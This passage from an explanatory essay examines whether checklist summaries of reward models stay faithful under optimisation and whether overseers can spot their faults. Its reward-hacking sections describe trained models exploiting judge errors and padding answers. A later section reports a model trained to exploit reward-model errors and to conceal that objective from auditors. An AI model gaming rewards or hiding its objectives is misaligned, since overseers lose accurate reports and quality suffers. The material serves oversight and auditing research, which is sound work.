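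The losses can be large in practice. Yu and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of up to 512 answers from a small Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, which is harder and less familiar, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal numbers on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from the score as a penalty for unusual answers. On GSM8K this raised the peak to 82.6% and left accuracy at 81.1% with 512 answers. The penalty works by reducing reliance on the reward model for answers where nobody has tested it, and an overseer has the same reason to distrust a summary of the reward model on those answers.

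Two reward models could also have the same tally, and match it on every pair, but have very different effects in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time rises tenfold when the variance of those scores falls by a factor of 1,000, other things being equal. A less accurate reward model that separates the answers more widely can produce better results in the same time.

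Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the most that true reward can rise is roughly

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(pM))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed divergence from the starting model, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes ln(pM), the labels contain no more information for optimization to use. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only 2.3 units of divergence, which is about how much the divergence of best-of-n increases when n grows tenfold. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern closely. The limit applies to anything learned from the labels alone, including a checklist, but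 a language model that applies the checklist also uses knowledge from its own training.

### Making the checklist the reward

If a summary is least reliable on the outputs that training favors, a developer could train on the checklist itself instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general case for this in 2019, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than explain black-box ones. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, but one that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

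Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Her claim is strongest when the data already come as meaningful features, such as the number of past offences, whereas a language model's answer is free text.

*Rubrics as Rewards* puts the proposal into practice. A language model wrote a separate list of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually working from a reference answer. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared explicit aggregation, which is a weighted sum of the items, with implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall score. The weighted sum used 1.0 for essential items,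 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by doctors, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a judge's overall verdict without a list. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes the fixed weighted sum as easier to control and interpret but potentially "brittle". GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench results, so a model that had learned to write answers this judge rates highly would have scored well. This weakens the HealthBench evidence but doesn't affect the multiple-choice result.

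The weights seem to have mattered little. When the researchers removed the labels that marked items as essential, important and so on, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with them. A short generic list with equal weights did poorly, but they attribute this to the generic items, which missed what particular questions required.

Written criteria can also need very little data. Xie and colleagues derived a set from only 70 preference pairs. With these criteria, the language model Qwen3-8B picked the right answer 80.9% of the time on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a conventional reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. Qwen3-8B already got about 74% without the criteria, so they added 6.5 points and the rest came from what the model already knew. That explains how 70 pairs could be enough, but it also means that the list shows only part of what decides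 the score.

Training on the score removes the residual only when the reward is an explicit formula applied to the list, because the count is then the score, given the judge's verdicts on the items. Two gaps remain: the judge may apply the items wrongly, and the items may not capture what people want. Training now rewards answers that exploit either gap. If the tally correlates .9 with real quality, the best of 100 answers by tally has a tally of 2.51 and a quality of 2.26, as in the first example.

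One of the published lists shows how large the second gap can be. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer, a single sentence naming ethanol, earns 36% of the available reward under the explicit formula, for reaching the correct conclusion and avoiding a pitfall. An answer that names benzene but meets every other item earns 81%. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers". The list rewards explaining what they do but not pointing out the strange word.

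### Items the judge should not have credited

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. "Reward hacking" is the field's term for training that raises the bias part while true quality stays level or falls.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how much of this comes from wrong verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific checklists, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had a panel of three leading language models check the items the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a verdict as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

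With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the scientific ones. The reward kept climbing, so watching it alone would not have revealed the problem. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. With the stronger judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end. Larger language models trained with the weak judge showed the same rise in wrong credits.

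The researchers sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, an item had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Splitting compound items into single requirements might prevent some of these errors but would make the list longer.

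*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge every 20 steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's scores by a constant, so it could not make one curve rise while the other falls. That is true of a fixed bias, but if the stronger judge dislikes long answers and the answers get longer during training, its scores could fall without any loss of quality.

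### Qualities the list leaves out

A stronger judge can't make up for what a checklist omits. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they graded without it. Their ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows.

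| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The checklists' weighting makes this result easy to understand. About 90% of the total weight was on items that require an answer to contain something, and under 9% was on items that require it to be accurate or to leave something out. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of item, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. The researchers note that these are correlations, and they trained only one model per setting. Their judges were also language models, which may share a bias against long answers, though the loss of factual correctness is harder to attribute to such a bias.

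*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) is more optimistic, based on work in image generation. It argues that explicit criteria applied by a fixed judge leave less room for reward hacking than a learned score does. Training on its criteria raised one image model from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions. This is good evidence that the criteria are useful, but only indirect evidence about reward hacking. The judge's weaknesses also stay fixed, and a model can learn to exploit them during training.

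If a written list heavily favors adding material, people can at least see the problem and correct it. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training. It also describes the method behind *Rubric Dropout*, which omits a random part of the list at every training step so that the language model never trains on quite the same list twice.

But adding penalties may not be enough. When *Rubrics as Rewards* removed the pitfall items from its lists, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. Its researchers suspect that the machine-written pitfalls were too vague, since writing a good one requires knowing how the model is likely to fail. HealthBench may also have been unable to show a benefit, because about three-quarters of the weight in its own checklists rewards including things, so a model that padded its answers would lose little.

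## Whether an overseer would notice

People can fix a checklist that overvalues adding material only after someone notices the problem. An overseer may have little more than the checklist and an agreement rate, and how much these help in noticing it depends on the task.

In the Saturn example, prediction means counting the five checklist items in a new pair of answers and naming the answer the reward model will score higher. Error detection means realizing that the count gives the wrong winner for a particular pair. Discovery means finding a preference that no item mentions, such as one for exclamation marks. An overseer could predict nine choices out of ten and still fail at the other two tasks. The checklist is enough for prediction, but error detection requires some reason to doubt it on a particular pair, and discovery requires an idea that isn't on it.

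### A visible formula and a bad prediction

The largest experiments on prediction and error detection are the four in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 3,800 people in total to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, usually with help from a model that was a weighted sum of the apartment's features. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

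In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

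Predicting the model's output well may even have made its errors harder to detect. In both experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's output still on the screen, so those who had guessed well saw a number that was too high. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, had no guessing step, yet participants who saw the weights once again corrected less than those who didn't, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, participants corrected more, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

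An overseer of a reward model has a harder job than these participants, who had the pricing model's exact weights and were looking for its mistakes. The overseer has only an approximate list and is looking for places where it misdescribes the reward model. But the participants were laypeople recruited online, and an expert who reads a list in search of trouble may get more from it. The researchers, for example, used the large bathroom weight to work out which apartments the model would overprice. The experiments also suggest two easy precautions for anyone using a tally: committing to a guess about the reward model's choice before seeing the count, and flagging the pairs on which the items conflict.

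### Faults that nobody mentioned

Discovery is harder to study, because the researchers have to know about a fault that the participants don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted the faults themselves. They trained image classifiers on data in which a spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, always appeared with one category. They counted a classifier as flawed only if adding the signal to other images switched its output to that category more than 85% of the time.

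In the human part of the study, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the flawed classifier:

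| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| How much named concepts mattered | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so people hesitated about the flawed classifier but didn't reject it. With a warning, only the people who saw named concepts rejected it, and even they gave the sound classifier a median of just 3, one point higher than the flawed one.

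The concept method is the closest of the three to a checklist, because it measures how much a classifier's output depends on concepts that a person has listed. Adebayo and colleagues also tested it without participants. The method exposed the flaw when they listed the planted tag or stripes as a concept, but it mostly missed another planted signal, a blurred background, even when that was listed. When they compared only the legitimate concepts, a statistical test could not tell the flawed classifier from the sound one. A checklist of a reward model has the same weakness, since its entries can all be correct whether or not the model also rewards something else.

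These were image classifiers, and the conclusion is open to dispute. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. However, it evaluates the explanation methods themselves, not whether a person using them would find the fault.

Some automated tools for reward models also need examples of the problem to start from. Beigi and colleagues use answers that someone has already recognized as exploiting the reward. They flag a feature of their reconstructed reward as suspicious if it adds to the reward on those answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. They report over 90% precision.

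### Understanding a reward function

Research on robots is closer to the subject, because people there have to understand a reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes four ways to test a person's understanding. The person can describe the function freely, select the features that matter, state which options it scores higher, or demonstrate the behaviour it would reward most.

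*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports their later experiments. When reward functions had more features, people understood them less well and found them more work. Giving people the reward information directly worked at every level of complexity. Simplified versions were the next most effective and reduced the workload when the function was complex. This favours short checklists, at least for prediction.

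The finding does not extend to error detection, which the tests don't measure. In one task from *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), participants see a grid whose regions are worth between −1 and +1 and choose the path that collects the most reward. Because the map of values they work from is correct, the task measures how well people use an accurate explanation and can't show whether they would catch an inaccurate one.

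People can see a reward function's exact formula and still be unsure of its effects. In a small study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose between reward functions for training an agent. When they saw only the functions, 55% (probably six of 11 people, judging by the reported percentages) did no better than chance at picking ones that improved the agent's behaviour. Several said they had to rely on intuition.

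None of these studies gave people a tally of a learned reward model. The most direct recent test of reward-model explanations, *RewardExplainer*, used language models as judges. Any claim about how well an overseer would do with a tally therefore extrapolates from studies about apartments, dog breeds and robots.

### Ratings of interpretability

Reviewers' ratings of how interpretable a summary is don't show whether it is faithful to the reward model. Suppose a developer writes two versions of a checklist that differ in one entry. One version has "is long: raises the score" and the other has "is long: lowers the score". Reviewers who see only the wording, and not the reward model's scores, have no reason to find either version clearer, yet at most one version matches those scores.

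How people feel about a model can also differ from how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but followed it no more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference even in confidence.

More careful grading helps somewhat. For *RewardExplainer*, He and colleagues had a language model grade explanations of why one answer scored higher than another. The grader saw both answers and checked whether each explanation described a real difference, in the right direction and at a sensible level of detail. For the reward model FsfairX, one set of explanations averaged 1.65 out of 2, but fewer than half passed a test in which the answers were edited and rescored. Explanations with higher grades usually passed more often,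 so the grade is useful for screening out poor ones.

### How many pairs to read

An overseer could skip ratings and read pairs of answers, comparing the tally's pick with the model's. If their picks differ on a share p of pairs, the chance that a random sample of n pairs includes at least one disagreement is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of pairs on which they differ | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
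|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The earlier veto example, in which one unlisted fault outweighs everything else, is very close to the middle row. Reading 300 pairs takes a few days, so the problem might seem manageable.

But the calculation assumes that the summary is otherwise perfect, so that a single miss stands out. Suppose the overseer checks the tally against human preference labels, and the tally already misses a quarter of them for other reasons. A sample of 299 pairs would then contain about 75 ordinary misses and three caused by the fault. The number of ordinary misses varies by chance by seven or eight between samples, so 78 misses would not look unusual. Measuring a rate near 25% to within one percentage point takes about 7,200 pairs, and the overseer would have to know in advance that 25% was the normal rate.

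Someone who suspects the right fault needs far fewer pairs. The tally is wrong on about half the pairs where exactly one answer has the fault. Thirty such pairs should therefore produce about 15 errors instead of the seven or eight otherwise expected, a gap of more than three standard deviations. The hard part is suspecting the fault in the first place. People in the dog-breed study who got no warning also lacked such a suspicion.

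### Using the model's own scores

Much of that noise disappears if the overseer compares the summary with the reward model's scores instead of the labels. If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels, a perfect summary of it will disagree with the other 25%. A developer who revises the checklist to match those labels will make it a worse summary of the reward model.

Hemenway and Wolfe took this approach with their essay scorers. The networks agreed well with human graders, at about .78 to .89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers interpreted which features mattered only after finding the method that best reproduced the networks' own scores.

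With scores, an overseer can also read the most informative pairs first. The overseer multiplies the tally by a constant to convert it into the model's units, subtracts the result from the model's score difference, and sorts the pairs by the size of the leftover. Suppose that ordinary leftovers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, that an unlisted fault shifts the score by 5, and that about 198 of 10,000 pairs have the fault in exactly one answer. Roughly 185 of those pairs will have a leftover larger than 3.5, along with about five ordinary pairs. Nearly all of the first 50 pairs would involve the fault, so an overseer could find it in an afternoon without having suspected it. This method also catches pairs where the tally picked the same winner as the model but got the margin badly wrong.

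Sorting works poorly for a small influence that is present everywhere, such as a slight preference for a particular prose style, because no single pair stands out. To find such an influence, someone has to think of a property that isn't on the list, and the overseer can then measure it and check whether it correlates with the leftovers. With 10,000 independent pairs, even a correlation of .1 is about ten times its standard error.

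He and colleagues automated part of the search. They looked at 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, and kept an explanation only if the model's choice contradicted a human preference and edits to the answers supported the explanation. They found six patterns that nobody had specified beforehand, including restating the user's own details, mentioning uses beyond the task, and wording advice more assertively.

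To see whether such patterns mattered, researchers added them to losing answers and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 points of the improvement came from targeting the patterns. For a newer reward model from Skywork, targeting the patterns added 0.4 points over ordinary data. The search found real weaknesses, but probably missed some important ones.

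### Editing one feature at a time

Once sorting shows where the summary fails, editing the answers can test why. In *RewardExplainer*, a language model is given two answers and told which one the reward model scored higher. It then writes short explanations such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". A second language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the reward model's score rises after the addition and falls after the removal. *RewardExplainer* uses the results to train the first model to write explanations that pass, then tests it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair.

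| Test, after training | Share of explanations that pass |
|---|---|
| A judge can tell from the explanation which answer scored higher | 82–92% |
| Adding the behaviour raises the score | 53–65% |
| Removing the behaviour lowers the score | 46–59% |
| Both edits work | 38–48% |

The explainer already knew which answer had won, so the first row shows only that the explanations point to the right answer, not that the explainer can predict it. The gap between the first and last rows means that many explanations describe a real difference between the answers, but one that did not reliably move the score in both directions.

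The edit tests are hard to interpret in absolute terms. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of worthless explanations would pass both tests by chance. But explanations from an older method passed each test only 25 to 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Some failures therefore seem to have a cause other than wrong explanations, probably that the rewriting model could not make the edit.

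A successful edit can reveal a lot about what a reward model values. One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. RM-Mistral gave 4.8 to an answer that worked through the steps and arrived at 24, and 2.4 to a bare answer of 4. Both are wrong, so an item for correctness could not separate them. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered the first score by about 3.6 points, to below that of the bare answer. An overseer would learn from this that visible working can raise the score even when it is wrong.

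However, an edit rarely changes only the item it is meant to test. In another case, the explanation was that the better answer asks the user to specify which kind of wave they mean. The rewriting model added such a question to the weaker answer, but it replaced an odd question about waves on the moon. The score rose by about 2.5 points, and either the addition or the removal could be responsible. An overseer can reduce this problem by trying several rewordings of each edit and comparing the score change with the effect of edits unrelated to the item.

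He and colleagues also merged their explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral, which could serve as a checklist. One entry favours plain answers with minimal digression, while another favours answers that expand beyond the question with background and wider implications. Both could be true of different prompts, but a tally would give each a point and often cancel them out. Even if each explanation passes edit tests on its own, a count of all 15 might not match the model.

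Nadaf's software also includes ready-made paired probes for suspected biases involving length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. Nadaf recommends that users supply their own, because the small built-in set can point to a problem but can't measure it reliably.

### Testing how the items combine

Single edits can't show whether the items add up. To apply Anderson's test of additivity to two items, an overseer scores four versions of an answer and computes

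interaction = r(both) − r(first only) − r(second only) + r(neither)

The result is zero if the items are additive. It is −8 in the earlier example, where rudeness and a factual error together lower the score by 10 points instead of 2. A ten-item list has 45 pairs, so testing all of them takes 56 versions of each answer (the original, ten single edits and 45 double ones). For 50 answers, that is 2,800 scores, which takes little compute, though someone has to check that the edits are sound. The test would still miss an effect that appears only when three items occur together.

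Swapping the composition rule takes even less work, because it reuses the same verdicts. The overseer computes a tally, a weighted sum and a priority rule, and looks only at the pairs where they pick different winners, since the other pairs can't show which rule fits better. Clifford and colleagues found that a count and a language-model judge with the same principles disagreed on about a fifth of pairs, so a sample of 1,000 could supply around 200 informative ones. If the tally matches the reward model on half of those and an alternative rule matches it on the other half, the data don't favour either.

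The tally should also be tested with different language models applying the items. Suppose it matches the reward model on 85% of pairs when one language model gives the verdicts, and on 70% when another does. Those 15 points depended on how the first model read the items, and an overseer may read them differently from both models. The most relevant figure is therefore how often the tally matches the reward model when people like the overseer apply the items, even if they can judge only a few hundred pairs.

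An overseer needs to repeat all of these checks on answers that score near the top and on outputs from different stages of training, because a tally that fits ordinary answers can rank the best ones poorly. Approving the summary once, before training starts, doesn't test it on the answers that training later produces.

### Audits with a planted objective

The most realistic exercise in discovery comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained a language model on documents describing 52 errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited the other five, which had appeared only in the documents.

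Four teams then investigated the model for concerning behaviour, without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find the objective.

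This is good evidence that skilled people can discover a hidden preference when they have enough access. An overseer with only a checklist can't put new questions to it, and so has less access than the fourth team had. The teams also knew to look for a problem, whereas an overseer reading a reassuring summary may not. They were auditing a language model that exploited reward-model errors, so the result applies only loosely to auditing a reward model itself. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model so that others can test their methods.

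Accurate evidence does not always help an auditor find a problem. Anthropic's *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and uses an AI agent as the auditor. Tools for examining the models' internals helped mainly on the easier cases. Some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone but often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent used them too little, could not separate the useful evidence from the noise, or failed to turn it into a correct hypothesis. People may do better, but they could fail to benefit from an accurate checklist for the same reasons.

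A study of tallies could use the same design. Researchers could plant a preference in a reward model and leave it out of the tally. They would give one group of overseers the tally, and give another the tally plus the ability to edit answers and see the new scores. They would record separately how often each group predicts the model's choices, catches a wrong count and names the planted preference.
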